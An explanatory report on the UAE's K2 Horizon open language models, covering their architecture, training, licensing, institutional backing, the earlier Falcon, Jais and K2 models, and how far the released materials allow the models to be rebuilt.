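# K2 Horizon and the UAE's strategy of fully open AI

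## The release and the ideas needed to understand it

K2 Horizon is a family of six large language models from the United Arab Emirates. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), the model-building laboratory of Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), released it on 3 September 2026. The models have between 0.9 billion and 375 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone may download and run them for free. IFM also promised to publish what it used to build them, including the training data, the code and the intermediate versions. In its announcement, MBZUAI (2026) called this the largest fully open model release in the history of AI.

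Most laboratories that spend heavily on a model withhold at least part of it. A Reuters story published in The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), contrasted the release with OpenAI and Anthropic, which neither offer their models for download nor disclose how they make them, and with Chinese developers who release the finished model but explain little of how they built it. Reuters also described the launch as part of the UAE's push to become a global AI hub. MBZUAI went further, writing that K2 Horizon "cements the UAE's leadership" in building advanced AI at national institutions. Eric Xing, the founder of IFM and president of the university, spoke of "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it".

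A state-founded university has spent heavily on K2 Horizon and given it to everyone, including the UAE's competitors. Explaining what the UAE gains strategically in return requires some technical terms.

### What a model consists of

A language model writes an essay or a computer program by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and adding it to the text. Five of the K2 Horizon models share a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest model has a vocabulary of only 64,256, so it needs more tokens to write the same sentence.

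A model makes each prediction by doing arithmetic with its parameters. These are stored in a file called the weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model without its maker's help, given a large enough machine. At two bytes per parameter, the flagship's weights take up 758 gigabytes and the smallest model's take up 2.2 gigabytes. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, recommends running the flagship on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which together have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory.

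Four of the six models are dense, which means that every token passes through all the main machinery of the model. The flagship is a mixture of experts. Text goes through 61 layers of calculation, and in all but the first three of them 193 small networks, the experts, take the place of one large one. One expert works on every token. A router scores the other 192 afresh for each token and activates the eight with the highest scores. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, the technical report that followed the launch in November, write the general rule as

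$$\mathrm{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i \in K(x)} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, $p_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives to that output, and $K(x)$ is the small set of experts the router has selected. The sum leaves out all the other experts, so about 6% of the flagship's parameters are used for any one token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and the server has to keep them all loaded.

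36B-A4B (36 billion parameters, about 4 billion active) also applies the same idea inside attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. The K2 Team calls this mixture-of-value attention, and it uses 4 of 64 experts per token.

### How training makes one

Training has three stages. In pre-training, IFM's developers gave the models text in stretches of about 8,000 tokens and adjusted the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. A model gets most of its knowledge and its general command of language from this stage, which also uses most of the computing. The flagship was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in several languages. The four middle models were pre-trained on about 22 trillion tokens each, and the smallest on 5 trillion.

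Mid-training continues the same exercise on more carefully chosen material. For the flagship, this came to about 1.9 trillion tokens, including many long documents and records of AI agents at work. The developers also lengthen the stretches of text from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 and then 512,000, which determines the context length, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once.

Post-training improves the model on chosen tasks, especially agentic ones, where it works through many steps with tools such as a search engine or a terminal. The K2 Team trained five versions of the flagship by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the outcome, and an update makes successful behaviour more likely. Each version specialised in one area: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, or following instructions, which includes not answering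 when that is right. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and closed the remaining gaps by training the merged model on worked demonstrations.

Throughout training, the developers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, about every 250 steps and usually kept one every 5,000. If a run goes wrong, they can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Outsiders who obtain the checkpoints can look for the point at which an ability appeared, or take a partly trained model and continue its training differently.

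### The six models

The sizes, context lengths and intended devices below come from the K2 Team, except for the descriptions of the intended devices for the 32B and 36B-A4B, which use the launch announcement's wording.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Context length (tokens) | Intended device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-0.9B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 131,072 | Phones and other devices with little memory |
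| K2-Horizon-3.7B | 5.1 | 3.8 | 524,288 | Consumer hardware |
| K2-Horizon-7B | 9.0 | 6.9 | 524,288 | Consumer hardware |
| K2-Horizon-32B | 34.8 | 32.2 | 524,288 | Local machine or on-premise server |
| K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B | 37.4 | 4.7 | 524,288 | Local machine or on-premise server |
| K2-Horizon-375B-A23B | 379.2 | 23.6 | 524,288 | Server with several GPUs |

Even the dense models have fewer active parameters than total ones, because the totals include two large tables that the active counts leave out. One table turns tokens into numbers at the start, and the other turns numbers back into tokens at the end. The parameter counts in the models' names leave them out too. *K2 Horizon 375B*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, includes the tables and so gives 26.67 billion active parameters for the flagship.

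The difference hardly matters for a very large model, but it makes the 3.7B a third bigger than its name suggests. MBZUAI advertises that model as having the best reasoning "under 4B", though its total is above 4 billion parameters. The 0.9B has a small vocabulary because, with the full 250,624 tokens, its tables would hold about 0.77 billion parameters, nearly as many as the rest of the model.

The intended devices have changed since the launch. In September MBZUAI described the 0.9B as a model for watches and glasses and the next two sizes as models for phones. By November the K2 Team described the 0.9B as a model for phones and the other two as models for "consumer hardware". The later description fits the model sizes better, because the 7B's weights take up 18 gigabytes, more than the memory of most phones, and shrink to around 4.5 gigabytes only when compressed to four bits per parameter.

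### Three degrees of openness

On the day K2 Horizon launched, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra, which is available only as a paid service. OpenAI runs the model and charges $10 per million tokens sent to it and $50 per million tokens it returns, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *K2 Horizon* for the German-language site KIberblick. Customers never hold the weights, and OpenAI can change the model, raise the price or end the service. A government that builds on the model therefore depends on OpenAI and on the country where the company is based.

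GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is open-weight. Developers of open-weight models let others download the weights, run them on their own machines and train them further, but keep the training data and much of the method private. Terms of use vary. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under its own licence, and Cornelißen warned that users have to check the licence of every release that a company advertises as open.

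K2 Horizon represents the third degree, fully open, in which the developer also releases the training data, code, logs and checkpoints. "Open source is much more than open weights," Xing said in a statement carried by the technology site tbreak. How completely IFM has released these materials needs separate examination, since Cornelißen could not access the data sets linked from the model pages the day after the launch.

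People use these three labels loosely, and even strict definitions differ on data. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) follows the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the common definition of open-source software. The Initiative's definition for AI requires a developer to release the complete code and enough information about the training data for others to build a substantially equivalent model, but the data may stay private. *Guidelines* still prefers open-source models for research because scientists can check whether test questions slipped into the training data and inflated the scores.

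IFM follows a stricter rule from LLM360, an open-model project linked to the institute. The project's founding paper, *LLM360* (2023), called for developers to publish the pre-training data itself, the training code and settings, the logs, and every checkpoint saved during training. The project published data, checkpoints and measurements from more than 360 points in training. It later released 140 intermediate checkpoints of a 65-billion-parameter predecessor of K2 Horizon, and the paper on that model, *LLM360 K2* (2025), restated the approach as "360° open source". The K2 Team adopts the LLM360 definition for all six new models, and it is the fair standard to judge them by.

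### The licence

Others need permission to use published files, and a licence grants it. IFM released the models and code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, which Cornelißen found listed on all six model pages. It allows anyone to use and modify the models, including commercially, and to distribute the original or modified versions. Users do not have to pay IFM or publish their changes. Anyone who distributes the models must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed.

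The licence also covers the contributors' patents on the work, though a user who sues over such patents loses that protection. It excludes no country or purpose, and its copyright permission is irrevocable, so IFM could not withdraw the models from a user who follows the terms. The training data carry the same licence, except for a collection of web text under CC BY 4.0, which mainly requires users to credit the source.

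### Who owns and funds the university

The Ruler of Abu Dhabi established MBZUAI through a law issued in September 2019. The law, published in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2019), makes the university a legal person in its own right and affiliates it to the Executive Council, the government of the emirate. The law has no article on ownership. The council's chairman appoints the trustees. They must keep the university's plans in line with the policy of the emirate and the country, and they send its yearly budget to the council for approval.

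The law lists annual appropriations from the Government of Abu Dhabi first among the university's sources of income, followed by fees, investment returns, donations and research money from public bodies and companies. It gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much of K2 Horizon's cost was paid with public money. Under the law, MBZUAI belongs to Abu Dhabi's public sector, and the federal government of the UAE neither appoints its trustees nor approves its budget. In practice, the university is less separate from the federal government, because the Ruler of Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is also President of the UAE.

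Control has since moved closer to the people who run Abu Dhabi's AI policy. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* announced a body, chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, that is responsible for the emirate's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* reported that Tahnoon was also national security adviser and chairman of two state investment funds and of G42, the technology group behind much of the country's AI computing.

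Tahnoon, as chairman of the new council, appointed the university's current trustees, according to MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025). Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of the state investor Mubadala, chairs the board. Its members include Xing, G42's chief executive Peng Xiao, and Lisa Su, who runs the American chipmaker AMD. The people who decide on the emirate's computing and investments therefore also oversee the university that gives its models away.

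The university launched IFM in May 2025 at an event in California. MBZUAI (2025) described a laboratory with sites in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Sunnyvale in Silicon Valley, and presented it as a step in the UAE's long-term plan to diversify its economy. Besides the K2 series, the institute develops Jais, an Arabic language model, and PAN, which simulates physical environments. The institute is not entirely national in character, since one of the two contacts listed in the technical report on K2 Horizon, Hector Liu, directs the Silicon Valley laboratory. The other contact is Xing.

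Several questions determine how far full openness sets the UAE apart from the closed American laboratories and the Chinese open-weight developers. Some concern how the release grew out of the country's earlier models, which files IFM has actually published, whether an outsider could rebuild a model from them, and how well the models perform. Others concern independence, since a country can own a model and still rely on foreign chips or other laboratories' models to make the next one. The remaining questions are what the national AI programme gains from a free product, what risks come with weights that nobody can withdraw, and whether officials and the press described the release accurately.

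## The UAE's earlier models, from Falcon to K2 Think V2

Two separate groups in the UAE began publishing large language models in 2023, three years before K2 Horizon. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi government research body, made Falcon to compete with the leading general models of the time. MBZUAI worked with two companies on Jais, a model for Arabic. Neither group published everything needed to reproduce its work. LLM360 introduced the practice of doing so, and IFM adopted it for the K2 models.

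| Model | Released | Makers | Parameters (billions) | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 2023 | TII | 7, 40 and 180 | Weights and part of the training data |
| Jais | August 2023 | Inception, MBZUAI, Cerebras | 13 | Weights |
| K2-65B | 2024 | LLM360 | 65 | Weights, data, code, logs and checkpoints |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | IFM, with G42 | 32 | Weights, code and post-training data |
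| K2-V2 | December 2025 | IFM | 70 | Weights, data and training history |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | IFM, with G42 and Cerebras | 70 | Weights, data and code |

### Falcon and its licences

TII released the largest Falcon model, with 180 billion parameters, in September 2023, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024). The Falcon LLM Team (2023) reported in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* that it trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. The team ranked it among the three best language models in the world then, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large.

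Besides the weights, TII published an extract of 600 billion tokens from its web data, about a sixth as many as it used to train the largest model. The team said it wanted to "foster open-science" and speed up the growth of an open ecosystem. Outsiders could study the extract but not repeat the training with it. Few could run the largest model, which needed at least 320 gigabytes of memory, compared with 15 for the smallest.

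TII also changed the terms of use. Falcon-40B's first licence required companies that earned large sums from the model to pay TII a royalty. TII soon dropped the royalty and moved the model to Apache 2.0, the licence that IFM later chose for K2 Horizon. TII wrote a new licence for Falcon-180B that allowed commercial use but required TII's permission to sell access to the model as a hosted service. The Falcon LLM Team described the whole series as having a "permissive license", although Falcon-180B's licence was more restrictive than Apache 2.0.

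### Jais and the shortage of Arabic text

Inception, a G42 company, developed Jais with MBZUAI and the American chipmaker Cerebras. Arabic has more than 400 million speakers, but developers had far less Arabic text to train on than English. Sahu, Jia and colleagues (*Jais and Jais-chat*, 2023) collected 55 billion tokens of Arabic text and machine-translated English Wikipedia and books to produce about 18 billion more. They used the combined Arabic text 1.6 times, which gave them 116 billion tokens, and added English text and computer code to reach 395 billion.

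The makers released two sets of weights, a base model and a version for conversation, to promote research on Arabic language models. They described the training data source by source but did not release it. Some of it came from Inception's own collection of news articles, and some from Books3, a set of books taken from a private file-sharing site. Describing such sources is easier than redistributing them, because publishing the text requires the right to do so.

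### K2-65B, the first large model in the K2 series

In 2024 LLM360 applied its rule of full release to K2-65B, K2 Horizon's 65-billion-parameter predecessor, so that outsiders could study and repeat the training. LLM360 had already published smaller models with their data and checkpoints in 2023, so MBZUAI's (2025) later description of K2-65B as "the world's first fully reproducible open-source foundation model" is hard to accept. K2-65B was much larger than those earlier models, and IFM's engineers started from its method of dividing the work among chips when they trained K2-V2.

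### K2 Think and its Chinese base model

IFM and G42 launched K2 Think on 9 September 2025 as a system for solving hard problems in mathematics, science and code. They built it on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of pre-training their own model (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *K2-Think*). A base model has been pre-trained and can continue a text, but it has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length.

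Cheng and colleagues chose a model of 32 billion parameters because it was strong enough to be useful and small enough for quick experiments. Another reason was that Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so any improvement would come from IFM's own training. They also wanted to learn how best to extend IFM's "in-house foundation models", so K2 Think looks like preparation for a system built on IFM's own base model.

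K2 Think's developers first trained the model on worked solutions from a public data set, then used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a program could check. Each time someone asks a question, a separate language model writes a plan, K2 Think produces three answers, and another outside model compares them in pairs to choose the best. Cerebras hardware made this process fast enough for conversation, at about 2,000 tokens per second.

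Officials presented K2 Think as a national achievement. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the chairman of MBZUAI's trustees, cited the UAE's commitment to systems "developed by our institutions and shared with the world". Xing said publishing it transparently would make AI cheaper, more reproducible and more accountable. MBZUAI also described it as "fully open source", from the training data to the software.

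The first K2 Think was not fully open by LLM360's definition. IFM could publish the data it had used to improve Qwen2.5, but Alibaba had kept that model's pre-training data private. MBZUAI effectively conceded this four months later, when it described the next version as the first to be open "from end-to-end".

### The criticism from ETH Zurich

Within days of the launch, researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab published *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. They searched IFM's training data for the questions used to test the model, examined how IFM had compared it with rival models, and ran it on MathArena, their own collection of competition mathematics problems.

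The ETH group's most serious finding was contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. The group found about half of the 173 questions from Omni-MATH-HARD, the largest mathematics test IFM had used, and about a fifth of the problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test. In the group's own tests, K2 Think without the outside models did worse at mathematics than GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI.

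The group also called the comparison unfair. IFM gave K2 Think three attempts and used outside models to plan and to choose among the answers, while each rival had one attempt and no outside help. IFM also ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS models below their highest reasoning setting.

Cheng and colleagues' own figures support much of this. They reported a combined mathematics score of 67.99 for K2 Think, just ahead of 67.20 for GPT-OSS 120B, a model nearly four times its size. That lead came from Omni-MATH-HARD, the test in which the ETH group found the most contamination. The combined score counts every question equally, and Omni-MATH-HARD has 173 of the 263, about two-thirds. If the four tests count equally instead, K2 Think averages 76.6, behind both GPT-OSS 120B at 78.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 at 77.8.

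K2 Think's headline score also depends on the outside models used as planner and judge. Cheng and colleagues published scores for their trained model without them, and these work out to 63.6 on the original measure, below the 65.78 scored by Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron, which also has 32 billion parameters. The extra steps are a legitimate way to get better answers, but someone who downloads only K2 Think's weights doesn't get the system that earned the headline score.

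Cheng and colleagues also made an error in describing the coding results. They wrote that K2 Think's 63.97 on LiveCodeBench was far above GPT-OSS 20B's 42.20, but their results table lists 73.22 for GPT-OSS 20B and 42.20 for another model.

The training may still have succeeded. Without any help, IFM's model solved 77.7% of the problems on AIME 2025, a difficult American school competition. But IFM needed stronger evidence to claim that a small model had matched much larger ones.

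*K2 Think V2* (2026), a post by the MBZUAI team that made the model, does not mention the ETH critique. But the team filtered its reinforcement-learning data to remove questions that overlapped with its main tests, and it cited an evaluation by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. These changes address part of the criticism but don't correct the September scores.

### K2-V2, a base model of IFM's own

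In December 2025, IFM published K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens in pre-training and another 2.7 trillion in mid-training. In *K2-V2*, the K2 Team (2025) promised to release the complete training data and the full training history along with the weights.

The team argued that developers were disclosing less as their models became more capable. It also thought openness was of little use if open models were weak, because researchers could not study advanced reasoning in a model that reasoned poorly. The team therefore wanted K2-V2 to be good enough to use as well as study. It also had a practical argument for publishing the training data. Companies that train a model further on their own documents often damage its older skills, and they can reduce the damage by mixing in some of the original data if they know what it was.

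The team's measurements of K2-V2 illustrate what researchers can learn from a full training history. After pre-training, the model solved none of the AIME 2025 problems. During mid-training, which included many worked examples of reasoning, it reached more than 80%, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was correct.

The team also tested whether K2-V2 had memorised questions from AIME 2025. Given the start of a question, it reproduced 14% of the following sentences word for word, compared with 23% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 10% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. K2-V2 did trail Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on one of the two coding tests.

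### What "fully sovereign" meant for K2 Think V2

IFM released K2 Think V2 on 27 January 2026. For this version, IFM replaced Alibaba's base model with K2-V2 and trained it on an expanded version of the earlier reinforcement-learning data. In the press release, MBZUAI (2026) called the launch a milestone for the UAE's "technological sovereignty". The team went further in its own post, describing the model as "100% sovereign" and trained only on data that IFM had curated.

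Switching the base model from Qwen2.5-32B to K2-V2 gave IFM more knowledge and control. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-32B under Apache 2.0, so IFM already had lasting permission to build on it. But IFM could not inspect the model's training data or retrain it with different data, and it would have depended on Alibaba for a better base model. With K2-V2, IFM could inspect and change the data and improve the base model itself. Outsiders could also now trace K2 Think V2 back to the start of pre-training.

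K2 Think V2 had more than twice as many parameters as the first K2 Think, which MBZUAI had promoted as proof that 32 billion could be enough. K2-V2 alone nearly matched the first K2 Think's scores, and further training produced K2 Think V2, which exceeded them. Artificial Analysis found that this training had reduced the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know, from 89% to a still high 52%. The team acknowledged that it had not yet trained the model in tool use, which IFM later made the focus of K2 Horizon.

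IFM curated the training data for K2-V2, but foreign companies' models generated part of it. A model from the French company Mistral generated the question-and-answer text that made up about 16% of the pre-training mix. For mid-training, IFM collected more than 250 million mathematical problems and used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to solve them. GPT-OSS-120B also generated most of the answers in the core data for the final stage, and its reasoning sometimes included the phrase "Now to answer as ChatGPT". IFM trained K2-V2 on American chips, Nvidia's H200s.

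MBZUAI's claim of sovereignty is reasonable if it means that IFM owns the base model, chose the data and can repeat the training, but too strong if it means independence from foreign technology. IFM had stopped building on a Chinese model's weights, but it still relied on text generated by Chinese, American and French models, a practice it continued with K2 Horizon.

### Falcon and Jais in 2026

TII no longer presents Falcon mainly as a rival to the largest models. In October 2026 it launched Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect, along with small models for transcribing speech and reading Arabic documents. Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of the dialect that includes everyday expressions, heritage and poetry, according to a report by the state news agency WAM in Al Bayan, *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية*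 (2026). TII said the model outscored every open Arabic or multilingual model in its comparison.

Faisal Al Bannai, who heads the council above TII, said that having such capabilities in the UAE left the country free to develop them and set its own priorities. The launch report listed TII's chat service as the place to use Falcon-Emirati and did not mention a licence or a release of the training data. Still, TII's chief researcher, Hakim Hacid, said in November that publishing models, tests and research builds trust, attracts talent and lets others build on the results, according to Al Bayan's *الابتكارات البحثية الإماراتية تعزز القدرات الوطنية في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). He also said Falcon had proved that advanced AI does not necessarily need enormous computing resources, which is very different from TII's message when it released Falcon-180B.

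*Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) describes models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that IFM, Inception and Cerebras trained from scratch on more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic and 1.6 trillion of other material. The team wanted to widen access to Arabic AI and encourage research in the region. It released the weights under a "commercially permissive license" and called the models open-weight, but also wrote of a "transparent and open philosophy".

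### Several policies on openness

The UAE's laboratories generally release model weights but differ in what else they publish. TII has used several licences and published part of its data for the early Falcon models. Jais's developers release its weights. IFM aims to publish everything for the K2 series, and with K2 Horizon it extended that aim from one base model to the full development of six models.

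IFM has taken both approaches, since it also helped to make Jais 2. The involvement of two partners in that project may explain the narrower release, though the Jais Team does not give that as a reason. Arabic data from Jais made up about 2% of K2-V2's pre-training mix, so IFM's promise to publish all of K2-V2's data covers some text from a project that releases only weights.

Full openness is thus IFM's policy for the K2 series, but the UAE has not adopted it for all its models. This is less surprising given that Abu Dhabi runs the two institutions separately. TII belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, which Al Bannai runs, while MBZUAI has its own trustees, and each has decided for itself what to release.

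## What was published, and whether the models can be rebuilt from it

When MBZUAI launched K2 Horizon, it promised that researchers could "inspect, reproduce, and adapt" all six models. Anyone with the weights can adapt a model, but reproducing one means training it again from the beginning, which requires the training text, code and settings. IFM had published only part of this material on launch day. It has since released much more, but not everything LLM360's definition requires.

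### What was available in September

MBZUAI announced on 3 September that it was releasing every model with "weights, code, training data, and methodology". But on the flagship's Hugging Face page, IFM wrote that it had released the final checkpoint, and that the intermediate checkpoints, the data and the training code "will be released". *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF*, an IFM page for one of the smaller models, described all of these materials as already public.

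Cornelißen noticed the discrepancy and tried the links on 4 September. The model pages linked to one data set for pre-training and another for mid-training. Both links returned HTTP 401, the error for a visitor without permission, and neither data set was among the 17 that IFM had made public. Cornelißen described this as an announcement made before delivery, not as fraud, and advised anyone who needed reproducibility to check again before relying on the models. Hector Liu's launch-day statement that developers could "verify every claim we make along the way" was therefore premature, especially for the flagship.

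### What IFM lists now

The K2 Team's November report opens with an inventory of everything published, with links to 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories. The numbers for the individual models and data sets add up to these totals, but the team names 18 repositories, not 17. The total may leave out llama.cpp, an existing program that IFM adapted.

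The training data come in five collections:

| Collection | Contents | Size (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| TxT360-v2 | Web pages and question-answering text | 5.29 |
| Math-Reasoning | Worked solutions, rewritten solutions and tutoring dialogues | 4.46 |
| Code-Reasoning | Programming tasks and solutions | 3.28 |
| SFT-Reasoning | Instructions and answers | 0.16 |
| Pretrain-Behaviors | Texts that demonstrate planning, reasoning and other behaviour | 8.37 |

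The documents in Pretrain-Behaviors, the largest collection, can be read in a browser. They include a plan for a shopping site's recommendation system and a study design on the prices of used motorcycles. Most of the text in the last four collections came from other developers' language models. Developers seldom publish synthetic data on this scale, and it is probably the most useful part of the release, because other teams can download it instead of generating trillions of tokens themselves.

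IFM published xLLM, the program that ran pre-training and mid-training, along with its reinforcement-learning system, its testing program and the tools that prepared the data. It also published the search index software that found source documents for the synthetic texts. The team gives the batch sizes, learning rates and number of steps for each model, so anyone rebuilding the models doesn't have to guess the main settings.

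The K2 Team published fewer checkpoints than LLM360's rule requires. IFM's Hugging Face profile still describes LLM360 as releasing "all model checkpoints, code, and data". At its usual interval, the team would have kept about 90 checkpoints from the flagship's pre-training alone, but it published 68 across all stages. LLM360 had released 140 for the much smaller K2-65B. Storage is one possible reason. If every published flagship checkpoint is as large as the final weights, the 68 take up about 52 terabytes, more than twice as much as all the training data.

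### What outsiders cannot get from IFM

The 21.6 terabytes exclude public data sets from other organisations, which the K2 Team also used but does not redistribute. The team had prepared about 9.4 trillion tokens of this material, including all the ordinary source code in the pre-training mix. About four-fifths of the material came from NVIDIA's Nemotron data sets. The team names each data set and the portions it used, so replacing the material mostly takes labour. But anyone rebuilding the models has to find the right versions and repeat the filtering, and some owners may have withdrawn their data.

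IFM also withholds its multilingual data, about 1.9 trillion prepared tokens in 17 languages, which made up roughly 7% of the pre-training mix. Outsiders can assemble much of this from public collections such as FineWeb2 and RedPajama, but not the Arabic data, because its core is the corpus that IFM and its partners built for Jais and never released. The K2 Team doesn't explain the decision, but copyright is a likely reason, as it was for Jais.

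IFM withheld the Arabic data, which is awkward for a release meant to represent the UAE. Arabic accounts for about 512 billion of the prepared tokens, or only about 2% of pre-training if IFM sampled each language in proportion to the tokens available. Leaving it out would barely change the cost of a rebuild or the model's English, but could noticeably weaken its Arabic.

The largest departure from full openness concerns the data for the later stages of training. The team's mid- and post-training sources hold 106 million documents and trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task), totaling 1.17 trillion tokens. IFM offers the pipelines that produced this data but not the finished data set, and tells outsiders to regenerate it themselves.

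Running the same pipelines will not produce the same data. The language models that write the tasks and solutions give different answers each time. IFM's developers also sent about 5 million requests to Keenable, an outside search service, whose results change as the web changes. The browser tasks start from live websites, which may have removed a page or button that a task depended on. Someone rebuilding the model would get data of the same kind, and might get a model of similar quality, but could not trace a particular behavior of K2 Horizon to the training example that produced it.

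Some of the material has no pipeline. The K2 Team turned 54,073 sessions from an internal coding-agent data set into 52,640 training conversations. Outsiders cannot recreate these sessions, which took place inside IFM, and the inventory does not list them. But part of the mid-training text seems to be available. The team set aside 543 billion tokens of long programming solutions for that stage and wrote that it had released the full Code-Reasoning collection they belong to.

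IFM was more open about these stages with its previous model, K2-V2. It released that model's mid-training data set, *TxT360-MidAS*, for download, and the *K2-V2* collection on Hugging Face also includes TxT360-3efforts, with about 9.5 million example conversations for post-training. In September the K2 Horizon model pages still linked to a mid-training data set, one of the two that Cornelißen could not open. The November inventory contains no such data set, so IFM seems to have dropped or postponed a planned release. The launch promise, as Cornelißen quoted it, covered training data "or" data recipes, which allowed IFM to withhold the data itself.

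### What a rebuild would cost

A common rule estimates the computing needed to train a model from its active parameters, $N$, and the number of training tokens, $D$. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For the flagship's pre-training and mid-training, this gives

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (23.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (17 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{24}$$

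operations. An Nvidia H200, the chip that IFM used, can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at the relevant precision. Large training runs achieve only part of that. Assuming 40%, the time on a single chip would be

$$\frac{2.4 \times 10^{24}}{0.4 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 3600} \approx 1.7 \text{ million hours}.$$

A cluster of 1,024 H200s would need about ten weeks. At an illustrative rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $5 million. Most university groups couldn't afford this, but a government, a large company or a well-funded laboratory could.

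The same calculation gives very different costs for the other models:

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Operations | H200-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 5.6 | 3.0 × 10²² | 21,000 |
| 3.7B | 23.8 | 5.4 × 10²³ | 380,000 |
| 36B-A4B | 23.8 | 6.7 × 10²³ | 470,000 |
| 7B | 23.8 | 9.9 × 10²³ | 700,000 |
| 375B-A23B | 17.0 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 million |
| 32B | 23.8 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 million |

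The 32B model would cost almost twice as much to rebuild as the flagship because it uses all its parameters for every token and was trained on more text. A modest research group could attempt to rebuild only the 0.9B model, which would take about two weeks on 64 H200s.

These are low estimates. Using vLLM's count of 26.67 billion active parameters, which includes the token tables, raises the flagship's total to 1.9 million hours. The rule also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. If every training sequence had been one continuous document, this work would have added as much as 37% to the flagship's estimate, much of it in the stages with 512,000 tokens of context.

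The K2 Team spent another 13.3 days on post-training for the flagship, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning. The final training on worked demonstrations used 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the earlier total. This rule is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model has to attempt each task many times, and every attempt needs a working environment such as a terminal or a search engine.

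IFM also paid for work that the formula leaves out. Its engineers rolled the flagship's pre-training back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times after something went wrong. The longest rollback discarded about 140 billion tokens of training, or 1% of the run. To choose the data mix, the team trained 33 small models for each of three candidate mixes. Anyone rebuilding the model can skip those experiments and download the synthetic pre-training data, but would have to pay to regenerate the data for the later stages.

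### How close a rebuild could come

Nobody appears to have published a rebuilt K2 Horizon model by early December 2026, so IFM's claim that its release is reproducible remains unconfirmed by outsiders. This is only weak evidence that the models can't be rebuilt, because the full inventory came out only in November and most of the models would take months to train on a cluster of ordinary size.

No one can make an exact copy without the missing data. Even with it, they would have to match the order of the training text, the software and every restart. An approximate rebuild looks much more feasible. The K2 Team trained the four middle models on the same 22-trillion-token corpus and found that their prediction errors fell along nearly the same curve after adjusting for their different final levels. Because the results were so consistent from 3.7 billion to 36 billion parameters, the recipe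 probably does not depend on a lucky run, although the same engineers trained all four models with the same software.

The flagship is harder to reproduce than those four models. IFM began training it before all the data pipelines were ready, and changed the data mix after 7 trillion tokens. The K2 Team charts the mix for the second phase, but says of the first only that the two phases together match the mix of the other models. Anyone rebuilding the flagship may have to work out the first phase's mix from the totals or look for it in the logs.

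Training failures also make the models harder to rebuild. During the flagship's pre-training, the error jumped at almost the same step in five of six attempts. The run got past it only when the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 3,500 steps earlier. Another team following the same recipe could hit such problems at different points and would need the experience to deal with them.

### What the checkpoints let researchers study

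Few researchers need to rebuild a model from the beginning. They can use the checkpoints to examine how it developed or to start a new experiment partway through training. Each checkpoint has a tag that anyone can use to load it.

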